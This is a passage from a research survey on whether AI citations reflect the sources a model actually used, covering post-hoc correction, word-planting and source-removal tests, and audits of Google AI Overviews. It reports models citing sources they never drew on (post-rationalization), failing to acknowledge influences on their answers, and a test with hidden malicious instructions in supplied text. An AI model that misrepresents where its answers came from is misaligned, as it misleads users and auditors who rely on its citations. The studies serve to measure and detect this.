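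Recent systems for writing long reports build the check into the drafting. The system in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives each part of a survey its own set of papers and checks the citations after every paragraph. If it finds an error, it rewrites the paragraph using a record of what went wrong. *Wyvern* (2026) checks each atomic claim against summaries of the cited sources, and goes to the full text only if the summaries don't seem to support it. Another agent then revises imprecise claims and deletes unsupported ones. Each verdict comes with a short reason that an auditor can read alongside the final text.

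### What a repair leaves in place

One objection is that editing an answer doesn't fix the cause of the error. Even after RARR corrects the nose passage, the same model may write "45 minutes" again. In a RAG system, the outdated leave page is still in the corpus after the answer is edited.

A supporter can reply that an answer from parametric memory has no source page to fix, so repairing the text may be the only option. Corrections can also serve as training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues collected more than 17,000 question-and-answer pairs with corrections and used them to train a small model to correct answers, but the models that made the mistakes stayed the same. For the handbook, it would be more useful to send each correction to whoever maintains the page, which none of these systems does by itself.

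Another objection, about citation faithfulness, is that evidence a system finds after answering can show that a claim has support, but not where the claim came from. An auditor trying to explain a wrong answer needs to know where it came from, though someone who only wants to know whether to believe the claim may not.

However, the checking process does leave its own record. For each edit, RARR can record the question, the snippet, the verdict and the change, and Chen and colleagues used such a record to sort PURR's failures by component. Maheshwari and colleagues also tried to trace a claim to its source using the model's attention scores, which measure how heavily it draws on each part of the prompt. In a toy test with four short sentences about cricket, the scores peaked near the right sentence, but the test is far too small to rely on.

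### What revision costs and what it breaks

Checking an answer can take much longer than generating it. Li and Flanigan found that RARR took 70 times as long, and RAC 3.9 times. FactCorrector compares each claim with each passage, so an answer with 20 claims and 60 passages needs roughly 1,200 model calls.

Asking the model to reread its own answer without searching takes less computation, but gives the check no new information. Huang points out that a model that has memorized a misconception can repeat it consistently and confidently. When gpt-oss-120b revised a set of history answers from memory alone in the FactCorrector tests, the share of supported claims fell sharply. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small models, those below about 8 billion parameters, correct themselves only with a strong external checker. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual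 reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that many systems that do search rely on a single search channel, so they miss whatever that channel doesn't cover.

An edit can also leave a text inconsistent. In one chain of reasoning from the RARR tests, Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR correctly changed five fingers to four but kept the conclusion that one hand was enough.

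A longer text contains more that an editor can damage. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five research agents from 2025 to revise their own reports. When the feedback asked for one missing point, the agents usually added it, with success rates above 90%. But they also weakened or dropped an average of 31% of the points the report already covered. When asked to change only the format, they damaged 21% of those points.

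Revision also damaged the citations. When the researchers asked Perplexity's agent simply to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Giving the revision to a separate editing model helped to protect the content, cutting the share of damaged points from 29.6% to 10.7% with OpenAI's agent. But sources supported 74.6% of the cited claims in that agent's original reports, and this share fell by 22 points when the agent revised its own work and by 30 when the separate editor did. Anyone who has a report revised this way would need to check its citations again.

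## The case that citations can mislead the person checking

Systems that supply sources first and systems that check afterwards both aim to cite pages that support their answers. Wallat and colleagues argue that even a supporting citation can mislead. A model can produce an answer from parametric memory, then find a passage that agrees with it and cite that passage, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the supporting source and assumes that the answer came from it.

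### Citing a source without using it

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document that gives Berlin as the capital and another about Bonn no longer being the capital. The model can also recall the answer from training. It answers "Berlin" and cites the Berlin document. The citation is faithful only if the model took the answer from that document, rather than recalling it and then finding a document to match. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way.

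A model can also cite a source that doesn't support its answer. A document saying that Bonn is no longer Germany's capital might help the model reach "Berlin", and the model might then cite that document even though it doesn't contain the answer. Or the system might retrieve only an old document that still lists Bonn as the capital. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory and cites that document, the answer is right but the citation doesn't support it. A reader can catch both errors by opening the cited document, but when the document does support the answer, opening it won't show whether the model used it.

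Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. By this definition, every citation added after the answer is written is unfaithful, so the researchers tested citations generated along with the answer, which can be faithful.

### Planting the answer's words in another passage

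Adding an irrelevant passage shouldn't change a faithful citation, as long as the answer stays the same. In the planting test, researchers copy a few words from a statement in the model's answer into a passage the model didn't cite for it. They then rerun the model to see whether it cites the altered passage.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They ran a compressed version on 1,444 real user questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then added to the prompt a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" inserted at the end. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the other two.

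| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases where the statement reappeared | Cases where the model cited the planted passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

These are shares of planted cases, not of ordinary citations. The researchers also left out about a third of the cases because the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer. With those included, the confirmed share is 39% of all 702 cases with a relevant, uncited passage. Command R+ cited about three of its five passages for each statement, so it could easily add another. But *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 57% as an upper figure for "current attributed RAG systems" without naming the model or describing the conditions.

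Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages contained enough information to produce the answer. The model reproduced the statement 14–21% of the time when given only the planted passage, and 30–43% of the time when given the passages it originally cited. They concluded that most planted passages didn't contain the claim. But they had expected the first rate to be near zero and the second to be higher. The model's wording seems to change whenever its prompt does, which makes any single change in a citation harder to interpret.

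### The missing control

A model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the comparison needed to rule this out. They ran the same test without the planted words and subtracted:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The researchers also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the planted passage only in place of the original. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

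The four models in the study shared one base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three were search agents that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that matched a reference. The table gives the attributable rate, in percent, when the researchers planted words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited for that sentence. Each question set had about 500 questions.

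| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

For these figures, a control without the planted words would be zero. It would use the original prompt, and the researchers ran the models so that the same prompt always gives the same answer. The original answer didn't cite that passage for that sentence. The 57% for Command R+ came from a similar placement, so the missing control probably doesn't explain it. The gap between 57% and 14% may have more to do with the different model, the one-citation rule and the cases that Wallat and colleagues left out.

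The control mattered much more when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the base model's rates were 79–90%. These high rates came entirely from how they had chosen the passages. They picked only passages that the original answer cited, so the control rate was 100%, and subtracting it left −10 to −21 points. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, they found a real effect of 11–20%, although only RAGTruth, at the low end, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

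Training that rewarded correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. R-Search did slightly worse than the base model on all four sets, and the three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since none of the rewards depended on whether a citation pointed to the source of the sentence. These agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to work from five fixed passages, so they might cite differently in ordinary use.

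### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan's test doesn't establish their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. In the Joker example, the model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times. If so, its original citation was faithful, and only the citation it gave after the four words were planted was wrong. The experiment shows that planting those words can redirect the citation, but it doesn't show where the model got the answer in either run.

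The researchers acknowledge that citing the cartoon passage could be a clumsy way of following the prompt, which told the model to answer only from the numbered passages. After the planting, the cartoon passage contained words from the answer. Checking flagged cases by hand would help show how often this happens, but the researchers haven't done so.

The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model could answer every question from memory and then cite whichever passage best supports the answer, ignoring a stray phrase at the end of an irrelevant passage. Its citations would all be unfaithful, but the test would not move any of them. The 14% therefore measures how often the choice of citation depends on matching words, and is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of unfaithful citation.

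That is still a serious weakness, but a careful reader can sometimes catch it. A cartoon plot summary ending in "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't support a claim about *The Dark Knight*, as anyone who reads the whole passage can see, though a reader who only searches the page for Ledger's name might miss it. Detecting the case that worried Wallat and colleagues most, in which the cited source fully supports the claim but the model never used it, requires evidence beyond the passage itself.

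### Looking inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, produces citations. They asked it short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and told it to cite the accompanying document only if the document was relevant. They ran each question twice, once with a supporting document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a similarly structured sentence about something else.

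They then copied some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, from one run into the other. After the answer, the model could either open a citation bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let D be the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. They measured the effect of each copy as

(D after copying − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the supporting document − D with the irrelevant document)

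A result of 1 means that copying those numbers fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Much of the effect came from the name "Uganda". An early layer processed the name in the document, and later layers carried the result to the same name in the question. The question's wording was identical in both runs, but copying the activations at that second "Uganda" could restore or remove the citation. This suggests that those activations encoded that the name also appeared in the document. Many components in the middle layers then contributed, and disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing.

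Van Dort and Heuss expected the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", to strongly influence whether it cited the document, but it wasn't among the strongest influences. They suggest that the model cites and answers through parallel processes, so it can cite a document because the names match, regardless of what produced the answer. Consistent with this, a 20% boost to the components that promote citing restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers.

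This evidence comes from one model with eight billion parameters, mostly given one document at a time. The supporting and irrelevant sentences had the same form and differed mainly in their names, so matching names worked well. A document about Uganda that left out its capital would have been a harder test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so the claim that answering and citing are separate is still a hypothesis. When they applied the same strengthening to questions that needed several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%.

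### Removing a source

A more direct way to test whether a source mattered is to remove it from the prompt. If the model still writes "20 days" without the leave page, the answer didn't depend on that page. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to score every sentence in the prompt.

Their method splits the supplied text into d sentences. It removes a random selection, then calculates f(v), the probability that the model would still write the original statement. Here v is a list with a 1 for each sentence that stays and a 0 for each that goes. After repeating this with different selections, the method fits a simple formula:

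log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed, and b is a constant. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours weights of zero and needs fewer runs. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

A removal test can reveal a cause that a support check misses. The handbook lets staff carry five unused days into the next year, but the sample answer gave ten. A support check would show only that no page supports the claim. A removal test could show that the answer depended on the sentence about five days, which would suggest that the model had misread it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, and their method ranked the hidden instruction as the strongest influence on the answer more than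 95% of the time.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to improve a model's citations. If C is all the supplied text, E the cited sentences and r the statement, they calculate

Necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

A citation's necessity is high if the statement becomes much less likely without the cited sentences, and its sufficiency is high if those sentences alone keep the statement likely. Choosing and training on citations with a high total of the two raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average citation score from 73.8 to 79.1. A separate model graded whether these citations supported the statements, not whether they influenced them. Rewarding influence therefore also improved support, at least on questions about long documents, where the model presumably relied less on memory.

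Removal tests can miss a source the model used when the same information is available elsewhere. If the leave page and the leaflet for new starters both give 20 days, removing either one may not change the answer, even if the model used both. The model may also have learned the figure in training. If it still writes "20 days" with both documents removed, it can answer without them, but it may have relied on them when they were there.

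The results also depend on what counts as an influence. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer whose citations matched the reference sources perfectly, although removing one cited source had little effect and removing any one of seven uncited sources changed the output. The study used a small model and compared the wording of its answers with and without each source. The threshold for influence was normally the median effect for that question, so about half the sources would count as influential whatever the model had done. A single example scored this way is weak evidence of a gap between what models cite and what they use.

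### Changing a fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model had used the passages it was given. They took a number that appeared in both the passages and the answer, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, they took this as a sign that it had answered from memory.

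When asked when the Seljuk Empire began, one model gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two passages that had been altered to give the year as 1866. The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion parameters, and one eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a main set of 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, and within the Qwen family this rate generally rose with size. Four of the six models cited passages for 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as they did for answers from the passages.

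An early version of the test roughly doubled the apparent problem because the researchers had changed dates in the text but not in the titles, so the true year still appeared in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The corrected rates still depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, and the model might well have used the passage if it had been correct.

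The same model could produce 220 of the original answers without any passages. When the passages gave a false number, it followed them in 191 of those 220 cases. A model's ability to recall an answer is therefore poor evidence that it ignored its sources.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which answers came from memory without rerunning the question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they tried. They think duplicate evidence caused the low score. Entailment models also did no better than chance. The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Their reasoning is sound for ordinary use, where the passage and the answer match. But in their experiment the passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a good support check should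 have detected the mismatch. The entailment models probably scored poorly because they handle changed dates badly.

The person checking can also ask the model what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven frontier models on questions that included a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion and at most once in four tries without it. Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that made no difference.

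Training can make a model's statements about what it relied on more accurate, if the statements in the training examples are accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the statement at the end of each answer to match the result of the removal test, then trained small models on these examples. For one model, average accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49% to 86%, where 50% is chance. The gains partly carried over to passages written to argue for a wrong answer. But even an accurate "relied on nothing" means only that removing the information wouldn't have changed the answer. The passage may still have strengthened an answer the model would have given anyway.

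### When an unused source matters

A supported citation is still useful to someone who only wants to check the claim. If the leave page gives 20 days, an employee can open it and confirm that, whether or not the model used it. A reliable page is evidence for what it contains, however the model reached its answer, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they describe a passage that agrees with a claim it didn't produce as "lacking confirmatory power". If the model hadn't used the page, their agreement may even count for a little more, just as agreement between two witnesses counts for more when they haven't spoken to each other.

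A cited page's agreement with the answer is weaker evidence if the model picked the page because it agreed. Suppose the prompt contains the old leave page, which gives 20 days, and a January memo that raises the allowance to 25. A model that recalls 20 from training could cite the old page and ignore the memo. The page would fully support the answer, and an employee who checked it carefully would still get the wrong allowance. To catch the error, they would need to see everything the system retrieved, including what it didn't cite.

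Whoever maintains the system has more reason to care about faithfulness. If an answer and the page it cites contain the same mistake, correcting the page may not fix the answer. A model that was answering from memory may repeat the mistake and cite the corrected page, which now contradicts it. It may also keep giving information from memory after the cited document is withdrawn. Checking whether the page supported the original answer would not have revealed either problem.

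## Which order of work gives better-supported answers

A system can search for sources before or after the model writes, and it can attach citations during the writing or afterwards. Most studies that compare these orders change both timings at once, so either change could explain their results.

### Support and accuracy in the early comparisons

In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues tested both orders on short factual questions people had typed into Google, with Wikipedia as the corpus. The retrieve-first system with the best-supported answers used a three-billion-parameter model, which answered from one retrieved passage and cited it. In the best system that searched for support after answering, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM answered from memory. Human raters judged 65.5% of the retrieve-first system's answers attributable to the cited passage, compared with 55.6% of PaLM's. But the retrieve-first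 system matched the reference answer only 41.1% of the time, compared with 49.5% for PaLM.

A model that reads a single passage usually gives an answer the passage supports, but that answer may still be wrong if the search picked a poor passage. When PaLM answered first, it could draw on everything it had learned, but the search then had to find a passage that stated PaLM's answer.

The results for other versions of these systems suggest that the trade came from reading a single passage, and not from retrieving first.

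| Search | Order of work | Matches reference answer (%) | Attributable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Retrieve first, read 50 passages | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Sparse | Find support afterwards | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| Dense | Retrieve first, read one passage | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| Dense | Retrieve first, read 50 passages | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Dense | Find support afterwards | 49.5 | 55.6 |

The retrieve-first system beat PaLM on both measures when it used dense search and 50 passages. It chose its citation after writing the answer, by taking the highest-ranked passage that contained that answer. When it always cited the top-ranked passage instead, only 51.0% of its answers were attributable.

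With sparse search, the two orders gave equally well-supported answers, so retrieving first helped only when the search was good. Retrieving first also had a training advantage, because the model that read the passages was trained on the full set of training questions, while PaLM saw 64 examples in its prompt.

The accuracy figures are rough too. Bohnet and colleagues found that exact matching marked some good answers wrong because they used different words, were more up to date than the reference, or gave another valid answer.

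A year later, Gao, Yen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on longer answers with their benchmark, ALCE. ChatGPT either read five passages and cited them as it wrote, or answered from memory and had a search tool add citations afterward. ALCE includes ambiguous factual questions (ASQA), questions that call for lists (QAMPARI), and questions that call for explanations (ELI5).

| Question set | Correctness, passages first | Correctness, citations added afterwards | Citation recall, passages first | Citation recall, citations added afterwards |
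|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

Reading passages first gave much better citation recall than answering from memory on all three sets, but the answers were less correct on two of them. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model. The answers from memory were often correct, but they were hard to match with a source because their wording differed from that of any retrieved passage.

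This was a weak version of citing afterwards. For each statement, the tool picked the closest match among 100 passages the system had already retrieved for the question. It never ran a new search for the statement, although supporters of checking afterwards see such searches as the method's main advantage.

### When the judge favours one order

ALCE used an entailment model to score citations, and the model may have scored citations too low when they were added after the answer was written. The evidence for this comes from *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which asked specialists in 32 fields to write questions from their own work and judge the answers.

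The specialists found complete support more often when GPT-4 read its sources before answering, but in those answers, 18% of the claims they thought needed a citation had none. When GPT-4 added citations after answering, every claim had one by design, but more of the citations gave incomplete support. The specialists rated 87–89% of the answers GPT-4 wrote without retrieval as useful, compared with 73–80% for systems that retrieved first.

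The retrieve-first systems also declined to answer 23% of questions when they used Google and 38% when they used a smaller, fixed collection of web pages. Declining may be the right response when a search finds nothing useful, but Malaviya and colleagues left those refusals out of the evaluation, so the retrieve-first scores cover only the questions the systems answered.

The researchers then ran the entailment model that ALCE uses on the claims that specialists had marked as fully supported. A perfect judge would have given each claim a score of 1. With Google as the search tool, the average score was 0.78 for systems that retrieved sources before answering and 0.24 for systems that added citations afterwards.

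In one example, GPT-4 wrote that baking soda or calcium carbonate raises the pH of acidic water. The passage found afterwards stated that alkalis raise pH and mentioned baking soda but not calcium carbonate. The specialist knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the citation, but the entailment model rejected it. A model that is given the passage before it writes probably stays closer to the passage's wording, so an entailment model can more easily accept its claims.

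The gap between 73.6 and 26.7 on ASQA is therefore probably larger than the real difference. Some of it is probably real, since Bohnet and colleagues' raters and Malaviya and colleagues' specialists also found better support when retrieval came first.

### Eight methods on four datasets

For high-stakes uses, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, instead recommend retrieving sources and adding citations after the answer is written. They reserve citing while writing for work where precision matters most, such as strict claim verification.

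They tested four methods of each kind, all but one using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Besides ALCE, they used the datasets LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). The main results compare the most elaborate method of each kind. Chain-of-Thought Citation reasons through the evidence and cites as it writes, while Citation-Enhanced Generation (CEG) looks for support after drafting.

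The researchers compared each method's citations with the reference citations in the dataset. Precision is the share of the method's citations that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference citations that it found. Their citation correctness combines the two:

Correctness = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These definitions differ from those of Liu and colleagues, who asked whether a citation supports its statement. Here, even a citation to a good source counts as wrong if the source isn't in the reference set.

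| Dataset | When the method cites | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Correctness (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | While writing | 23.9 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 37.2 |
| ALCE | Afterwards | 62.6 | 31.8 | 42.2 | 74.8 |
| FEVER | While writing | 100.0 | 88.1 | 93.7 | 27.2 |
| FEVER | Afterwards | 82.7 | 71.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |

On ALCE, citing after writing did better on every measure. On FEVER, Saxena and colleagues report a trade-off between precision and coverage. Citing while writing was 94% correct but had only 27% coverage, while citing afterwards had 74% coverage but was less correct (75% in their text, 77% in their results table).

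This trade-off is plausible, because a system that cites only when its confidence is very high will make few bad citations but leave many claims without one. A system that cites something for every sentence will leave few claims uncited but make many bad citations, as in ExpertQA. An employee in a hurry might want one link that is sure to be right, while someone auditing the handbook might want the broader list, because a page with a low confidence score could be the January memo that changed the leave allowance.

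The FEVER scores are poor evidence for the trade-off, though. Saxena and colleagues define coverage as the proportion of reference citations that appear in the response, which is almost exactly their definition of recall. The two scores should therefore be nearly the same, yet the method that cited while writing scored 88.1% on recall and 27.2% on coverage. If the recall scores are right, that method beat the other on both precision and recall, and there was no trade-off. One of the paper's figures uses the label "entailed coverage", so the researchers may have measured how much of the text the evidence supported, although that isn't how they define coverage in the paper.

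On ALCE, citing after writing the answer still has higher recall. However, it found about a third of the reference citations, fewer than the three quarters a reader might expect from the coverage figure.

### What else differed between the methods

The two elaborate methods differ in more than timing. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that CEG regenerates its answer until every sentence has a supporting document. Some of CEG's advantage may therefore come from changing the text, so a good score for CEG doesn't show that adding citations is enough. A good score for post-hoc citation also doesn't show that post-hoc correction works.

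Saxena and colleagues also ran a plain RAG version of each order, which makes a fairer comparison.

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing (%) | Correctness, citing afterwards (%) | Coverage, citing while writing (%) | Coverage, citing afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
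| FEVER | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

Citing after writing had higher coverage on all four datasets, but citing while writing scored higher on correctness on three. On ALCE, the elaborate methods differed by 22 points on correctness, while the plain versions differed by two.

Each dataset was built for one order of work, so the researchers had to adapt it for the other. For ALCE and LongBench-Cite, they produced a draft without citations and had the methods that cite afterwards add them. For REASONS, which originally asks for the source of an existing sentence, a model that cites while writing had to rewrite the sentence with a citation chosen from a list of titles. FEVER also supplies the claim in advance. Neither REASONS nor FEVER requires a model to work out an answer, so their results mainly show how well a model matches a known sentence to a source.

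Saxena and colleagues conclude that retrieval brought the largest gains in both orders of work. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for citing while writing and from 21% to 67% for citing afterwards. But on ALCE, correctness for the simplest method of citing afterwards was 88.1% without retrieval and 34.0% with it. That method's precision without retrieval was 100%, which would be remarkable for a model citing from memory.

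The label "without retrieval" may be misleading, because the prompt used under that label for citing while writing already contained numbered source sentences. The system only skipped the search step. In the printed prompt for citing afterwards, the model is told to give an answer with citations in a single response, so it is also unclear how much of the answer it had written before it began to cite.

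The human evaluation avoids the problem with coverage. Two library staff with experience of checking AI citations judged 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. They found every claim properly supported in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of responses with citations written along with the answer. They found at least one "hallucinated" citation in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second.

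The 78% and 37% add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the responses that cited afterwards had both full support and a "hallucinated" citation. This is possible because "hallucinated" covered real sources outside the reference set as well as sources that don't exist.

The nine-point difference is an average over all methods and datasets, but the two orders weren't tested on the same mix of datasets. In the results tables, one method of citing while writing was tested only on ALCE and LongBench-Cite, and one method of citing afterwards only on REASONS. If the human evaluation had the same gaps, some of the difference could come from the datasets rather than the order of work.

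### The 2026 comparisons

Yu and colleagues tested CEG again in 2026, on ALCE with Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model Saxena and colleagues used. This time CEG did worse than a plain prompt that supplied five passages and asked the model to add citations as it wrote. CEG averaged 29.6 on a score that combines citation recall and precision, while the plain prompt averaged 35.3. CEG also scored lower on correctness, at 15.3 against 22.1.

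This study used ALCE's own measures, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared citations with a reference set. The order that does better on ALCE can therefore depend on how researchers score the citations. ExpertQA showed that ALCE's entailment model may undervalue evidence that a system finds after writing.

Training a model to cite while it writes can make its answers less correct. Yu and colleagues found this when they compared a model trained on answers containing citations with one trained on the same data with the citations removed. They suggest that the citation marks disrupt the writing patterns the model learned earlier. Their own method, which gives each mark a representation built from the cited document, improved both citations and correctness.

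Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared ways of citing both a document and the exact words in it. On questions from ASQA, writing first and retrieving evidence afterwards scored 93.7 out of 100 for citing the right documents, while the best method of citing while writing scored 74.6. On questions from ExpertQA, the scores were 82.5 and 65.8. On biomedical questions, however, citing while writing scored higher, at 58.1 against 47.4.

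On ASQA, where the score was high, there were few wrong documents to choose. The questions came with an average of only 1.6 documents, and the search for evidence covered only those. The biomedical questions came with five.

Finding the right words within a document was harder with both orders of work. On biomedical questions, the best method of citing while writing scored 44.0 on this, compared with 16.8 for retrieving evidence afterwards. On ASQA, retrieving evidence afterwards scored 75.1, higher than every other method.

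These results come from models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Yeginbergen and colleagues leave open whether the patterns hold for larger models or for models trained to cite.

### Holding the search constant

*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) compared two orders of work. The model either cited paragraphs as it wrote its answer, or wrote the answer first and a search tool then picked the paragraphs. In both cases the model had the whole document from the start. The table gives the average quality of the evidence over six tasks, including questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports.

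| Model | Citing while writing | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 48.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on the tasks | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 46.2 |
| Longchat-7B | 10.5 | 40.5 |

The larger models and the specially trained one produced better citations when they cited while writing, with almost no effect on the quality of their answers. The two small models that relied on prompting did far better with a search tool, probably because they couldn't follow the instructions for citing. If the same pattern holds for newer models, an advantage for citing afterwards with an eight-billion-parameter model may disappear with a stronger one. But the most capable model in these comparisons, GPT-4, is now several generations old.

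The experiment still mixes timing with the choice of tool, because GPT-4 picked its own evidence while writing, but a much simpler search program picked it afterwards. Buchmann and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4 could do as well by rereading its finished answer and then choosing the evidence. On summaries of government reports, the search program matched or beat the citations that each of the five models made while writing. Summaries repeat much of a document's wording, which makes the source easy to find.

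Buchmann and colleagues also tested retrieval before writing, giving the model only a few paragraphs that a search had selected. For GPT-4, this lowered average answer quality from 55.0 to 49.0 and evidence quality from 60.3 to 44.0. If the whole staff handbook fits in the prompt, searching it first could leave out the paragraph the model needs.

Many current systems search before writing, but they differ in when they choose citations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode as choosing citations as they write, and Claude's search mode as selecting the evidence beforehand. A relevant passage can be dropped before the writing starts if evidence is selected first, or overlooked in the prompt if the model cites as it writes.

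A system can also choose its citations after it writes the answer. *MegaMem* (2026) retrieves a limited set of passages, has the model answer only from those, and then uses a separate step to identify the documents that support the answer. This step cut the average number of documents shown to the reader from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. An auditor would have less than half as many documents to open, but the count doesn't measure whether the right ones were kept.

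The step can remove sources from the list, but it can't correct an answer that misreads them.

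## How often citations in working systems support the claims

Laboratory comparisons mostly use small models and fixed collections of documents. Far more people read answers from products that search the live web, such as AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Google says the summaries have more than two billion users and "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might".

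Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested whether the pages cited in Google's AI overviews support the claims made there. For 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected the searches trending in the United States and entered each one into Google from a fresh browser. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an overview, with a median of eight cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims in these overviews lacked support in the cited pages.

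### How the audit judged 98,020 claims

The researchers used one language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for both stages of the check. It first broke each overview into atomic claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense on its own. For example, it split an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft into 13 claims about the dates, the venues, the start of each round and the channels showing it.

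The model then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6 |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | 4.4 |
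| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1.4 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) | 2.7 |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0 |

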